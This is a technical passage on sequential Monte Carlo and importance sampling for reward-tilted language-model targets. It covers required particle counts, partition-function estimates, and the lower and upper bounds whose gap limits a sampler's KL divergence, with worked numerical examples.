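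The last column is for one particle that uses the twist-induced proposal, for which Zhu and Lu prove a total variation error of at most 2Hε. If ε is 0.0005, this bound is 0.064, whereas with the base model as the proposal, the theorem requires about 25,000 particles to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. A proposal that uses the twist can therefore replace a very large number of particles, but only when the twist is already very accurate. It also takes more computation per step, because the sampler has to evaluate the twist for many possible continuations before choosing one. Zhu and Lu extend their analysis to other proposals, where the user has to balance the number of particles against the computation needed to draw from the proposal and calculate the weights.

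A single guided particle can't reach arbitrary accuracy on its own. Zhu and Lu correct it with Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes a complete new text and accepts or rejects it after comparing it with the current one. When ε is of order 1/H, the running time of the corrected method grows with log(1/δ) and H³, while that of SMC grows with 1/δ and H².

The two theories give very different particle counts for some twists. Suppose a twist is up to 20% too high for some partial texts and correct for the others, and the errors don't tend to build up. The Bellman error can be 0.2, in which case Zhu and Lu's formula requires more than 10³⁰ particles. But χ²ₜ is at most 0.0083, so the theorem of Golowich and colleagues requires about 970,000 particles for H = 64 and C = 2, only slightly more than for a perfect twist. The counts differ because the Bellman error treats all local inconsistencies as if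 they might compound, while χ²ₜ measures the twist's error at step t after any cancellation. For a twist with moderate random errors, the χ² result seems much more relevant.

### Which of these quantities can a user estimate?

A user knows K and H and can choose δ. The other quantities depend on the target, on the perfect twist, or on a maximum over all partial texts.

Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that their theorem may have little practical use, because people turn to importance sampling when they don't understand the target well enough to compute KL. For a reward-tilted target, KL from the base model is the average of log φ over texts drawn from the target, minus log Z. A reliable estimate of that average requires samples from the target.

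Pass/fail potentials are an exception, because the share of base-model draws that pass estimates Z, and the required sample size is 1/Z up to a modest factor. If 3 out of 100 draws pass, getting one pass takes about 33 draws on average, and a batch of 100 has a 5% chance of containing no passes. If none of the 100 pass, the user still learns that Z is probably below 3%.

C is harder to compute. Golowich and colleagues call it essentially impossible, even in experiments where they chose the target so that they could sample from it, and they used KL per token as an average-case substitute. A bounded reward still limits C, because no step can raise the expected potential by more than the full range of φ. With β = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 22,000. At that value of C and H = 64, the theorem requires 9 billion particles even if the twist is perfect.

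Estimating the χ²ₜ terms requires target samples and the perfect twist. Golowich and colleagues had both, but in one experiment the estimates still varied too much to be usable, so they reported KL there too. They also report that the χ² values in their language-model experiments were far larger than the number of particles, though the samplers still used the twist effectively. This suggests that the bound is far too pessimistic for such problems.

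The Bellman error is the easiest to examine, because checking it requires neither target samples nor the perfect twist. One draws many next steps from the base model after a partial text, averages ψ over them, and compares the average with ψ before the step. A gap of 10% means that ε is at least 0.1, apart from sampling noise in the average. Small gaps at a thousand partial texts don't prove that ε is small, because ε is the maximum over all partial texts and the largest gap may follow an opening that the base model almost never generates.

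## What can be learned from the estimated partition function alone?

The theorems on sample size depend on quantities that users can rarely compute, but estimating the partition function Z takes almost no extra computation because the sampler has already computed the weights. In simple importance sampling, the estimate Ẑ is the mean weight of the batch. SMC builds the estimate in stages.

### The estimate for SMC

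If the sampler resamples at every step, the estimate after H steps is

Ẑ = (mean incremental weight at step 1) × (mean at step 2) × … × (mean at step H).

Each mean estimates the factor by which the sum of p0 × ψ over all partial texts changes when the texts grow by one step. The sum starts at 1, so the product of these factors is Z. The product needs the last factor because it brings in the true potential φ. The pseudocode of Zhao and colleagues stops one step early, although their formula includes the last step.

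Most samplers resample only occasionally, and the particles carry unequal weights when they don't resample. To estimate the partition function, one then multiplies each particle's incremental weights over each stretch without resampling, averages the K products for that stretch, and multiplies the averages of all the stretches.

Suppose two particles take two steps without resampling, with incremental weights of 1 and 1 for the first particle and 3 and 3 for the second. The products are 1 and 9, so Ẑ is their average, 5. Averaging each step separately would give 2 × 2 = 4, which is wrong. The second average should count each particle in proportion to the weight it already has, which makes it 2.5 instead of 2 and gives 2 × 2.5 = 5.

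*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj et al., 2026) uses both versions with Power-SMC, which resamples only occasionally. Its theory covers the correct estimate, but its main experiments average each step separately. The two versions rank problems almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.98 in every setting, so the per-step average is good enough for the paper's main purpose of predicting which answers are right. It is not good enough for judging a sampler, because the guarantees described below apply only to the correct estimate.

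### Why the estimate is right on average

In simple importance sampling, the expected weight is the sum of q × (p0 × φ / q) over all texts, which is Z. So Ẑ is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is Z for every K.

The same is true of SMC. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues prove this one operation at a time by tracking the product of the averages so far. When a particle gains a token, its incremental weight corrects, on average, for drawing the token from q instead of the base model. During resampling, a particle with a share W of the weight receives K × W copies on average, so the expected total for any set of partial texts stays the same. At the last step, the expected total is the sum of p0 × φ.

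The proof holds for any positive twist function, even when the decision to resample depends on the particles, as it does under the ESS rule. The same reasoning covers Chopthin resampling if the unequal weights are carried forward. It doesn't cover the weight floor that Ahmadi and colleagues add before resampling, because the floor raises small weights without compensating for the increase.

An unbiased estimate can be wrong in every run. In the original worked example, with K = 100, Ẑ is 1 in 90.5% of runs, 10.98 in 9.1%, and at least 20.96 in the rest. The average is exactly 1.998, but no run gives a value close to that. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) warn in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* that this is common, and that an unbiased estimate can fall far below Z with overwhelming probability, offset by occasional huge values.

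### Why its logarithm is too low, and what the shortfall measures

Because Z can vary over many orders of magnitude, people usually work with log Z. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the mean of log Ẑ is at most log Z. In the worked example, log Ẑ is 0 in most runs and 2.40 in most of the others. Its mean is 0.23, while log Z is 0.69.

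The shortfall, here 0.46 nats, limits the sampler's error. Loula and colleagues show this for importance sampling by comparing two ways of producing a batch in which one text is marked as the returned one:

- The sampler draws K texts from the proposal and marks one in proportion to its weight.
- An imaginary procedure draws one text from the target, marks it, puts it in a random position and fills the other K − 1 positions from the proposal.

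For any given batch and mark, the first probability divided by the second is exactly Z / Ẑ. The KL divergence of the first procedure from the second is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the sampler's runs, which is the shortfall. If we now ignore the unmarked texts, the divergence can't increase. What remains is the output distribution on one side and the target on the other, so

KL(output ‖ target) ≤ log Z − mean of log Ẑ.

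The same argument applies to SMC if the comparison includes every token drawn and every resampling choice. In the worked example, the bound is 0.46 and the true divergence is 0.40.

The shortfall, log Z minus the mean of log Ẑ, is an upper bound on KL(output ‖ target), but users can't compute it because they don't know log Z. The bound must also be tight to be useful. A sampler that reproduces half of the target perfectly and never returns the rest has a KL of only 0.69 nats, so the shortfall must be smaller than that to rule it out.

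### How far one run can overshoot

Ẑ is never negative and its average is Z, so it can't often be much larger than Z. By Markov's inequality, one run overstates log Z by more than c nats with probability at most exp(−c), for any c above zero. In the worked example, a batch that contains a rare text overstates log Z by at least 1.70 nats. This happens in 9.5% of runs, which is within the inequality's bound of 18%.

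The guarantee holds for every K, however bad the twist. Subtracting 3 nats from the log Ẑ of a single run gives a lower bound on log Z with a probability of at least 95%. This no longer holds for the largest estimate from many runs, because the bound on the probability of overshooting grows in proportion to the number of runs. The guarantee is stronger for the smallest estimate, because R independent runs all overshoot by more than c with probability at most exp(−Rc). The smallest of ten estimates therefore exceeds log Z by more than 0.3 nats at most 5% of the time.

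Grosse and colleagues consider an error of a few nats insignificant in their field, which uses log Z to compare statistical models. The same error is large for a text sampler, because missing half of the target's probability mass lowers the log Z estimate by only 0.69 nats. Missing a region usually makes the estimate too low, and there is no matching guarantee against underestimates.

### Comparing samplers on one target

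The lower bound is most useful for comparing samplers. Two samplers with the same prompt and potential have the same log Z, so if one has a mean log Ẑ that is 2 nats higher, its shortfall is 2 nats smaller, even if log Z is unknown. But both samplers must compute their weights from the same p0 × φ. If one uses base-model probabilities at a different temperature, for example, it estimates a different Z.

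Loula and colleagues made this comparison in four domains: goals in a planning language, Python code for data science, SQL queries, and descriptions of molecules. In each domain they chose one problem of median accuracy and ran three methods 100 times each with K = 10. The first method sampled without correcting the weights for the distortion that masking causes, the second was importance sampling with the correction, and the third added resampling to the second. Leaving out the correction gave a significantly lower bound in all four domains. Resampling raised the bound significantly for data science and planning goals but made no significant difference for SQL and molecules.

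Their potentials are pass/fail, so if every particle in a run fails, Ẑ is 0 and log Ẑ is minus infinity. One such run makes the average minus infinity too. With a pass rate of 1% and K = 10, every particle fails in 90% of runs of importance sampling from the base model. The paper therefore evaluates a version of each sampler that restarts until it returns a passing text. Averaging log Ẑ over the successful runs and adding the logarithm of the success rate again gives a lower bound on log Z.

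Testing only one problem per domain makes the evidence weaker than necessary. The paper's stated reason is that log Z differs between problems. But log Z cancels when we subtract one sampler's bound from another's on the same problem, so these differences can be averaged over any number of problems.

A higher bound also doesn't prove that a sampler is better. The shortfall includes a contribution from the unmarked texts, which the user never sees, and this contribution differs between samplers. In the worked example, importance sampling with K = 1,000 has a shortfall of 0.12 nats, but its output diverges from the target by only 0.035 nats. A sampler that draws a single text and returns rare ones 30% of the time has no unmarked texts, so its shortfall equals its divergence, 0.08 nats. The single-text sampler therefore has the higher bound, although its output is further from the target. Small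 differences in the bound between samplers of different kinds or sizes are thus weak evidence of which is better.

### Raising K

When K is too small, the mean of log Ẑ usually rises as K increases. For simple importance sampling it can never fall, because the mean of a large batch is also the average of the means of all its smaller sub-batches, and Jensen's inequality applies to those. A user can therefore double K repeatedly and see whether the estimate is still climbing. In the worked example, the exact values are (in nats, except K):

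| K | Mean of log Ẑ (log Z is 0.69) | Shortfall | Half the variance of log Ẑ | KL(output ‖ target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.0003 |

At large K, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/K and the divergence in proportion to 1/K², so the bound overstates the divergence by a growing factor. An estimate that is still rising by a hundredth of a nat is no cause for concern.

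Real samplers can be much further from convergence. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Power-SMC with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH500, with the base probability raised to the power α = 4 as the target. They report their results as the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different texts, which equals log Z / (1 − α). With α = 4, one nat of entropy is therefore three nats of log Z, with the sign reversed. Using the correct form of the estimate, they obtained:

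| K | Mean entropy estimate | Mean of log Ẑ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.3 | −75.9 |
| 32 | 23.2 | −69.6 |
| 64 | 22.6 | −67.8 |

The estimate rises by 6.3 nats and then by another 1.8, so it has not levelled off by K = 64. Apart from sampling noise, the average shortfall at K = 8 must be at least about 8 nats. Because the shortfall is only an upper limit on the divergence, a value this large doesn't show whether the outputs at K = 8 are right or wrong.

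A flat estimate is harder to interpret than a rising one. In the worked example, the mean rises steadily with K, but a user who makes one run with K = 100 and another with K = 200 has a 74% chance of drawing no rare text in either, in which case both runs give exactly 0.

### Repeating runs

Repeated runs show how much log Ẑ varies, and under one assumption the variation reveals the shortfall. Suppose log Ẑ has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The average of Ẑ is then exp(m + v/2). Because Ẑ is unbiased, this must equal Z, so

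log Z − m = v / 2.

If Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z and log Ẑ is approximately normal, the mean of log Ẑ falls below log Z by about half the variance of log Ẑ. A standard deviation of 0.2 nats across repeated runs therefore implies a shortfall of about 0.02 nats, while a standard deviation of 2 nats implies a shortfall of about 2 nats. Normality is plausible when many steps each contribute a little to log Ẑ and no single draw has much effect.

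In the worked example, the rule is accurate at K = 10,000, when each batch contains about ten rare texts. At K = 100 it gives 0.25 instead of 0.46, even with the exact variance. It is also accurate at K = 1,000, but only by coincidence, since log Ẑ is exactly 0 in 37% of those runs and its distribution is far from normal.

We can avoid the assumption by averaging Ẑ over the runs before taking the logarithm. The average of several unbiased estimates is also unbiased, so its expected logarithm is again a lower bound on log Z, and a tighter one. On average, the logarithm of the averaged estimate exceeds the mean of the separate logarithms by no more than the true shortfall. In the worked example, this difference averages 0.34 nats for ten runs at K = 100.

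Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran their sampler ten times on each of 50 problems. The standard deviation of the entropy estimate was typically 8.3% of its mean with K = 8 particles and 4.7% with K = 32. The problems ranked in nearly the same order in both halves of the runs, with a rank correlation of 0.993. They conclude that even one run with eight particles reliably identifies the hard problems.

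The same figures are much less reassuring as a check on the sampler. For a problem with an entropy of 23 nats, 4.7% is about 1.1 nats of entropy, or 3.2 nats of log Z. The half-variance rule then gives a shortfall of about 5 nats at K = 32. This figure is rough because the repeated runs used the stepwise average, for which the rule has no justification, and because the estimates may not be close to normal. But a bound of 5 nats would not rule out a sampler that covers only 1% of the target.

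### Agreement on a wrong value

All these uses fail when no run reaches the missing region. If a user repeats the worked example ten times with K = 100, there is a 37% chance that all ten runs miss the rare text. Every estimate of log Z is then exactly 0, so the variance is also 0. The half-variance rule and averaging Ẑ before taking the logarithm both give a shortfall of zero. The true log Z is 0.69, and the rare text, which holds half the target's probability, is missing from all thousand texts.

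Trying a different algorithm helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Grosse and colleagues report Iain Murray's observation that seemingly very different estimators can agree on nearly the same value with high confidence and still be very far from the truth.

Disagreement between samplers is more informative than agreement. Large overestimates of Z are rare, unlike large underestimates, so when two samplers for the same target give clearly different values, the higher one is usually closer to log Z. Suppose the base-model proposal estimates log Z as 0, but ten runs of a second sampler, which uses a twist-induced proposal with a nearly perfect twist, all give about 0.69. If log Z were 0, each run would have overestimated Z by a factor of two. By Markov's inequality, the probability that ten independent runs would all do so is at most about one in a thousand. The estimate of 0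 is therefore almost certainly too low, and the first sampler needs more particles or a better proposal.

### Mass that a truncated proposal can never reach

Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p, so adding particles cannot produce a text that needs any other token. The lemma of Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues covers this case. With a truncated proposal, the average of Ẑ is the sum of p0 × φ over the reachable texts only. This sum equals Z if the proposal can produce every text in the target, and is smaller otherwise. Jensen's and Markov's inequalities still apply, so log Ẑ remains a valid lower bound on log Z, but as K grows it converges to the logarithm of the smaller sum.

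The remaining gap is log(1/s), where s is the share of the target that the proposal can reach. Small losses at each step compound. If truncation excludes each token of a target text with 1% probability, a 500-token text has a 0.7% chance of being reachable, and the estimate settles 5 nats too low. The output distribution approaches the target restricted to reachable texts, so KL(output ‖ target) is also 5 nats, and KL(target ‖ output) is infinite.

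This affects the entropy figures above. The paper explains the fall from 25.3 to 22.6 as a bias that disappears as K grows. But its lemma proves convergence to the true entropy only for proposals that can produce every text, and the experiments used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which rules some texts out. Some of the bias may therefore remain however large K gets. That part could be small, since raising probabilities to the fourth power often puts nearly all the probability on one token, but the experiments don't measure it.

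The checks in this section can't detect such a loss if every run uses the same truncation. If top-p sampling excludes the rare texts in the worked example, every weight is 0.999, so log Ẑ is −0.001 in every run at every K, which is too low by exactly log 2. Rerunning the sampler without truncation can reveal the loss, but only if it draws one of the excluded texts, which happens in 9.5% of runs at K = 100.

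## How do upper and lower bounds together limit the sampler's error?

Exact samples from the target would reveal a truncated proposal much sooner. In the worked example, half of exact samples are rare texts. If top-p sampling excludes those texts, the proposal gives them probability zero, and their importance weight p0 × φ / q is infinite. Two exact samples would therefore reveal the fault with probability 3/4.

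Exact samples also give an upper bound on log Z. Grosse and colleagues developed the idea in 2015 for statistical models, and Zhao and colleagues adapted it in 2024 to SMC for language models. The difference between the upper and lower bounds, called the bound gap, limits the KL divergence between output and target in both directions, including KL(target ‖ output), which is large when the output misses a region of the target.

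### Why an upper bound needs an exact sample

Grosse and colleagues wanted to compare statistical models by how well they explain data. Each model has a prior distribution over its unknown parameters. The target is the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data, and Z is the probability that the model assigns to the data. Finding regions of high probability is enough to show that Z is large. Showing that Z is no larger is much harder, because it requires ruling out further regions that no run has visited. An exact sample helps because its chance of falling in any region is the probability that the target gives that region, whether or not the sampler can find it.

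The simplest upper bound uses the reciprocals of the weights. The average of 1/w over the target equals 1/Z, provided the target gives some probability to everything the proposal can produce. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of 1/Z is too low on average, so the resulting estimate of log Z is too high on average. In the worked example, with the base model as proposal, a single exact sample gives an estimate of log 1 = 0 if it is ordinary and log 999 = 6.91 if it is rare. The average estimate is 3.45, a valid but very loose upper bound on log Z, which is 0.69.

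Grosse and colleagues attribute this looseness to the single large step between two very different distributions. They replace it with many small steps, running a sampler in reverse from an exact posterior sample back to the prior. For SMC, this means starting with all the data and deleting one observation at a time. They call the method bidirectional Monte Carlo because ordinary runs give a lower bound on log Z and reversed runs give an upper bound. Both bounds converge to log Z with enough computation, and they treat log Z as known once the bounds agree to within about a nat.

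### The upper-bound run, step by step

The version by Zhao and colleagues also starts from an exact sample, but it runs forwards. It is ordinary SMC with one text fixed in advance:

1. Obtain an exact target sample y, and choose one of the K slots at random to hold it.
2. Extend every particle. The chosen slot takes the next token of y, and the other slots draw their next tokens from the proposal.
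3. Compute the incremental weights of all K particles with the usual formula.
4. When it is time to resample, choose a new slot at random and put the opening of y into it. Fill each of the other K − 1 slots by drawing from all K particles in proportion to their weights. These draws may copy the opening of y again, and the extra copies then continue with tokens from the proposal.
5. When the texts are complete, compute log Ẑ from the weights as in an ordinary run.
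6. Repeat with fresh exact samples, and average the values of log Ẑ.

Without resampling, the procedure reduces to placing one exact sample among K − 1 draws from the proposal. The proposal, the twist function, K and the rule for when to resample must match the sampler under test. Step 4 assumes multinomial resampling, which fills the slots independently. Systematic resampling makes the slots depend on each other, so reserving one changes how the rest must be filled.

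The reserved copy lets the procedure detect a bad twist. Suppose the first token determines whether a text is rare, and the twist assigns 0.001 to rare openings and 1 to ordinary ones, when the correct values are 999 and 1. With K = 100 and resampling after the first token, a run without the reserved copy deletes almost every rare opening. In all but about one such run in 10,000, log Ẑ is close to 0, the final ESS is 100, and the sampler returns an ordinary text.

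When the exact sample in an upper-bound run is rare, resampling can't delete it. At the last step its incremental weight is φ/ψ = 999/0.001, or 999,000, and log Ẑ is about 9.2. Half of all exact samples are rare, so the upper bound averages about 4.6, while the lower bound stays near 0.

### Why the two averages enclose log Z

The proof treats a complete run as a single random object made up of every token drawn for every particle, every choice of which particle to copy, and the final pick. Ordinary SMC and the upper-bound procedure can produce the same runs, but with different probabilities. In the upper-bound procedure, the exact sample counts as the final pick. The previous section used this comparison for the lower bound, where the upper-bound procedure was only hypothetical. With an exact sample, one can run it.

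Take a particular run in which SMC resamples at every step, and let y be the returned text. The two procedures treat the other particles identically, so in the ratio of probabilities everything cancels except the factors for y and its ancestors:

- In ordinary SMC, these are the proposal probability of each token of y, and at each step the share of the total weight held by the particle that carries y.
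- In the upper-bound procedure, they are σ(y) for the whole text and 1/K for each choice of slot.

Dividing the second set by the first gives

σ(y) × [product over steps of the mean weight] / [product over steps of (y's weight × its proposal probability)].

The product of the mean weights is Ẑ. In the other product, the proposal probabilities cancel and so do the twist values of successive steps, which leaves p0(y) φ(y). Since σ(y) is p0(y) φ(y) / Z,

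(probability of the run under the upper-bound procedure) / (its probability under ordinary SMC) = Ẑ / Z.

The upper-bound procedure therefore produces the same runs as the sampler but multiplies each run's frequency by Ẑ/Z, so runs that the sampler produces too rarely to be noticed can become common. In the worked example with K = 100, 9.1% of ordinary runs contain exactly one rare text, and their Ẑ is 5.5 times Z. These runs make up 49.8% of upper-bound runs.

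Both bounds follow from taking logarithms. The average of log(Ẑ/Z) over upper-bound runs is the KL divergence of the upper-bound procedure from ordinary SMC. Over ordinary runs, the average is minus the KL divergence in the other direction. Writing U for the distribution of upper-bound runs and S for that of ordinary runs,

- mean of log Ẑ over upper-bound runs = log Z + KL(U ‖ S)
- mean of log Ẑ over ordinary runs = log Z − KL(S ‖ U).

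Neither divergence can be negative, so log Z lies between the two means. The gap between these bounds is exactly KL(U ‖ S) + KL(S ‖ U).

If we now ignore everything except the returned text, as in the proof for the lower bound, U becomes the target, because the final pick is an exact sample. S becomes the sampler's output distribution. Neither divergence can increase, so

KL(target ‖ output) + KL(output ‖ target) ≤ bound gap.

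Grosse and colleagues had already used this kind of gap to bound KL(output ‖ target) for samplers with a single particle. Zhao and colleagues' argument covers any number of particles and also bounds KL(target ‖ output).

### What a gap of 1.11 nats allows

Both bounds can be calculated exactly for the original worked example. With K = 100 and no resampling, the lower bound is 0.23 nats and the upper bound is 1.34, a gap of 1.11. The two divergences limited by this gap are 0.57 and 0.40, for a total of 0.97. The gap is therefore close to the true error, even though ESS is at its maximum of 100 in nine runs out of ten.

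A gap in nats is easier to judge after translating it into shares of the output. If some set of texts has probability s under the target and r under the sampler, then the gap is at least

(s − r) × log[ s(1 − r) / (r(1 − s)) ].

With s = 0.5 and a gap of 1.11, r can't be below 7%. The sampler actually returns rare texts 8.7% of the time. The same calculation for other values of K gives:

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap | Sum of the two KLs | Least rate of rare texts the gap allows | Actual rate |
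|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 3.45 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.34 | 1.11 | 0.97 | 7% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.071 | 27% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 42% | 49% |

With K = 1 there are no other particles to ignore, so the gap equals the sum of the divergences. As K grows, the gap overstates the divergences by a growing factor, just as the lower bound's shortfall does.

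By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is also at most half the square root of the gap. Certifying a distance of at most 0.1 therefore requires a gap of 0.04 nats or less.

The gap between the bounds limits the sampler's error much less for small parts of the target. If a kind of text makes up 1% of the target, a sampler with a gap of just 0.025 nats could still return it as little as 0.07% of the time. The gap alone is therefore not a reliable check for someone using a sampler to look for an uncommon harm.

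### How many exact samples it takes

The upper bound holds only on average, so a single run can fall well below the true value. In the worked example with K = 100, an upper-bound run gives 0 whenever its exact sample is ordinary and none of the other 99 texts is rare, which happens 45% of the time. An ordinary run gives 0 in 90.5% of cases, so a user who makes one run of each has a 41% chance of finding a gap of zero.

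Grosse and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of such errors for their reversed runs, and the same reasoning applies here. The average of Z/Ẑ over upper-bound runs is 1, so by Markov's inequality a single run understates log Z by more than c nats with probability at most exp(−c). For an error of 0.69 nats, the limit is 50%, close to the 45% in the example. As with the lower bound, a margin of 3 nats gives 95% confidence but is too wide for checking a text sampler.

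Averaging upper-bound runs works better. In the example, a single run has a standard deviation of 1.23 nats. The average of ten runs with fresh exact samples falls below log Z only about 3% of the time, and averaging a hundred reduces the standard error to 0.12 nats. Adding a hundred ordinary runs would typically give an estimated gap between about 1.0 and 1.25 nats.

Each upper-bound run needs a different exact sample. Zhao and colleagues write that a single exact sample is enough to obtain an upper bound, and this is true on average over the choice of that sample. But suppose a user makes a thousand upper-bound runs with the same exact sample. The runs average 2.46 if that sample is rare and 0.23 if it is ordinary, and 0.23 is also the lower bound to two decimals. Half of all such users would find the two bounds nearly equal, with a tiny standard error, at a value 0.46 nats too low.

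A hundred exact samples have a 37% chance of missing a region that holds 1% of the target's probability. The exact samples in the worked example are so informative because the missing region holds half the target's probability.

### Exact samples by rejection

Rejection sampling produces exact samples whenever the potential has a known maximum. It draws a text from the base model, keeps it with probability φ(y) / (maximum of φ), and otherwise draws again. The share of draws kept is Z divided by the maximum. In the worked example this is 1.998/999, or 0.2%, so each exact sample takes 500 draws on average. A hundred exact samples take about 50,000 draws, five times as many as a hundred ordinary runs with K = 100.

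For a pass/fail potential the maximum is 1, which also works for a potential that is a classifier's probability. For exp(β × reward) with rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum is exp(β), and the method can be much slower. In the earlier example with β = 10 and a target spread evenly over all rewards, Z is about 10 and the maximum is about 22,000, so about one draw in 2,200 is accepted.

Zhao and colleagues used rejection sampling to check samplers that generate toxic stories. Their base model was a small children's-story model, and the target distribution included only texts that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. They report that getting exact samples this way can take hundreds of thousands of draws. A better proposal than the base model would need fewer draws, but rejection sampling then requires the maximum of p0 × φ / q, which is usually unknown.

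If the sampler's own outputs replace exact samples because exact ones take too much computation, the result is no longer an upper bound. At K = 100 in the worked example, 8.7% of the sampler's outputs are rare texts, and upper-bound runs built on them average 0.42 nats. The lower bound is 0.23, so the gap appears to be 0.19 instead of 1.11, and the true log Z of 0.69 is above both the lower bound and the supposed upper bound. Grosse and colleagues warn of the same problem when the approximate samples come from a sampler that has missed an important region.

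### Exact samples by simulating the condition

The other main source of exact posterior samples is simulated data, which Grosse and colleagues used for all their experiments. They drew parameters from the prior and then simulated data from those parameters. This gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and then the parameters from the posterior, so the parameters are an exact posterior sample for the simulated data.

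Zhao and colleagues apply this to infilling, where the sampler must write an opening that leads to a given continuation. The base model writes 25 tokens. The last ten serve as the given continuation, and the first 15 are an exact sample of the openings that lead to it. This method rejects no draws, however improbable the continuation is.

The method gives one exact sample per condition. To get a second opening for the same continuation, the user would have to keep sampling until the model produced the same ten tokens again. Results for a single condition therefore have the same weakness as results from a single reused sample. Averages over many conditions are still valid, because the upper-bound estimate for each condition is on average at least that condition's log Z. Zhao and colleagues average over 2,000 continuations. An average gap of 0.1 nats would limit the average divergence to 0.1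 nats, but the sampler could still have a divergence of 2 nats on one continuation in twenty.

The user also doesn't choose the conditions. Grosse and colleagues know of no way to get accurate upper bounds for real data, and recommend using simulated data that resemble the real data, which gives a rough guide but no guarantee. To get such data, they fixed settings such as the noise level by hand, because drawing them from a broad prior usually gave datasets whose structure was either undetectable or obvious. Continuations generated by the base model may likewise be easier for the sampler than the ones users supply.

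For most alignment targets, this method has no advantage over rejection sampling. A potential between 0 and 1 can be treated as the probability that a text passes an imaginary test, and the test can be simulated along with the text. But only a fraction Z of the simulations pass, and the rest are wasted because the user wants texts that pass. Simulating the condition saves work only when any outcome would make a useful test case.

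Golowich and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing targets that are easy to sample. In their prompt-switching task, the base distribution is a model's output for one prompt, and the target is the same model's output for another. For example, the second prompt might add an instruction to write a story about a dragon as a news article. The potential φ is the text's probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. Each exact sample takes one draw from the model with the second prompt. Z is known to be 1, because p0 × φ is the text's probability under the second prompt, and these probabilities add up to 1. The mean of log Ẑ over ordinary runs therefore gives a limit on KL(output ‖ target) without an upper bound on log Z. The task is artificial, since nobody needs SMC to sample from a model with a different prompt, but it lets researchers test a sampler's settings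 with little compute.

### Is the gap too loose to be useful?

Golowich and colleagues say they did not use partition-function estimates in their experiments partly because the bounds are guaranteed to be tight only if SMC is accurate.

This is correct, and it matters for their purpose of comparing the amount of error across many tasks. It matters less for certifying a sampler. A sampler with a large error must have a large gap, so a small gap, measured with enough exact samples, is good evidence of accuracy. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the error may lie in the particles that the user never sees.

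Their own example with texts of zeros and ones and a perfect twist shows how large this effect can be. For 64 digits and K = 32, the gap is about 0.22 nats, while the two divergences it limits add up to about 0.006. This gap only shows that the total variation distance is at most 0.24, when it is actually about 0.03.

The gap in this example is close to H/(9K) nats, where H is the number of digits and K is the number of particles. For 64 digits, 10 particles achieve an error of 0.1, but certifying that error takes about 180. The general theorem of Golowich and colleagues requires hundreds of thousands of particles for the same guarantee, because it must hold for the worst problem that meets its conditions, whereas the gap is measured on the actual problem.

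Their other reason is that the bounds don't identify the causes of an error, such as C, the largest factor by which one step can raise a text's expected potential. The gap is indeed a single number for the whole run, but with exact samples and the bounds on log Z, one can estimate the KL divergence of the target from the base model, their average-case substitute for C.

### Other samplers, and small numbers of particles

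The proof arguably covers only SMC and importance sampling. It requires the sampler to return each particle with a probability equal to its share of the weight, so it does not apply when the sampler returns the heaviest particle or takes a vote.

But log Z belongs to the target and not to the sampler, so bounds from one sampler can help to judge another. Zhao and colleagues use this for models that have been trained towards the target. If q(y) is the probability that such a model gives to a text, then

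- KL(q ‖ target) = average of log[q / (p0 × φ)] over the model's texts, plus log Z
- KL(target ‖ q) = average of log[(p0 × φ) / q] over exact samples, minus log Z.

Everything except log Z can be estimated by drawing texts and computing their probabilities. If SMC with many particles places log Z between 0.68 and 0.70, each divergence is known to within 0.02 nats, apart from sampling noise. Unseen particles don't loosen the bounds further, because the model draws only one text. The method doesn't work for best-of-N or for voting, where q(y) is itself intractable.

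The same approach helps when there are too few particles for a tight gap. In the worked example, one large calculation with K = 10,000 narrows log Z to 0.68–0.70. The mean of log Ẑ at K = 100 is 0.23, so the limit on KL(output ‖ target) at K = 100 is between 0.45 and 0.47 nats. This separates the two parts of the gap but can't shrink it, which can be a serious limitation for long texts. With 1,000 digits instead of 64 and K = 32, the gap is about 3.5 nats, so the bounds guarantee almost nothing, even though the total variation distance is only about 0.12.

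### Does anyone with exact samples need a sampler?

Rejection sampling does better than importance sampling in the worked example. It takes 500 draws on average and returns rare texts exactly half the time, while importance sampling with K = 1,000 returns them 37% of the time. For a pass/fail potential with the base model as proposal, importance sampling that restarts until a text passes gains nothing over rejection sampling. Another sampler is worth using only if it has a good twist or proposal, or if the potential's maximum is so far above its typical values that rejection sampling discards nearly every draw.

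In those cases, a developer can collect exact samples once and then use the sampler many times. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar approach to training, in which one uses rejection sampling to train the twist and then uses the trained twist to generate texts. If an exact toxic story takes 200,000 draws, a hundred of them take 20 million. That is practical for a single audit of a small model, but not for every text one wants to generate.

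Each prompt has its own target and its own Z, so a small gap on one prompt does not guarantee a small gap on another. The audit therefore supports the sampler's later use only by analogy. The prompts in the audit are also likely to be easier than average. Rejection sampling takes little compute when high-potential texts are common, which is also when SMC finds them most easily. A developer who tests only prompts where exact sampling is feasible will probably overestimate the sampler's accuracy on the others.

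Changing the strength of the reward raises the same problem. Zhao and colleagues could draw exact samples by rejection when the potential was the classifier's probability of toxicity. When they made the target steeper by raising that probability to the tenth power, they had no exact samples and could only show an example of the sampler's output.

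## What have the two-sided bounds shown about language models?

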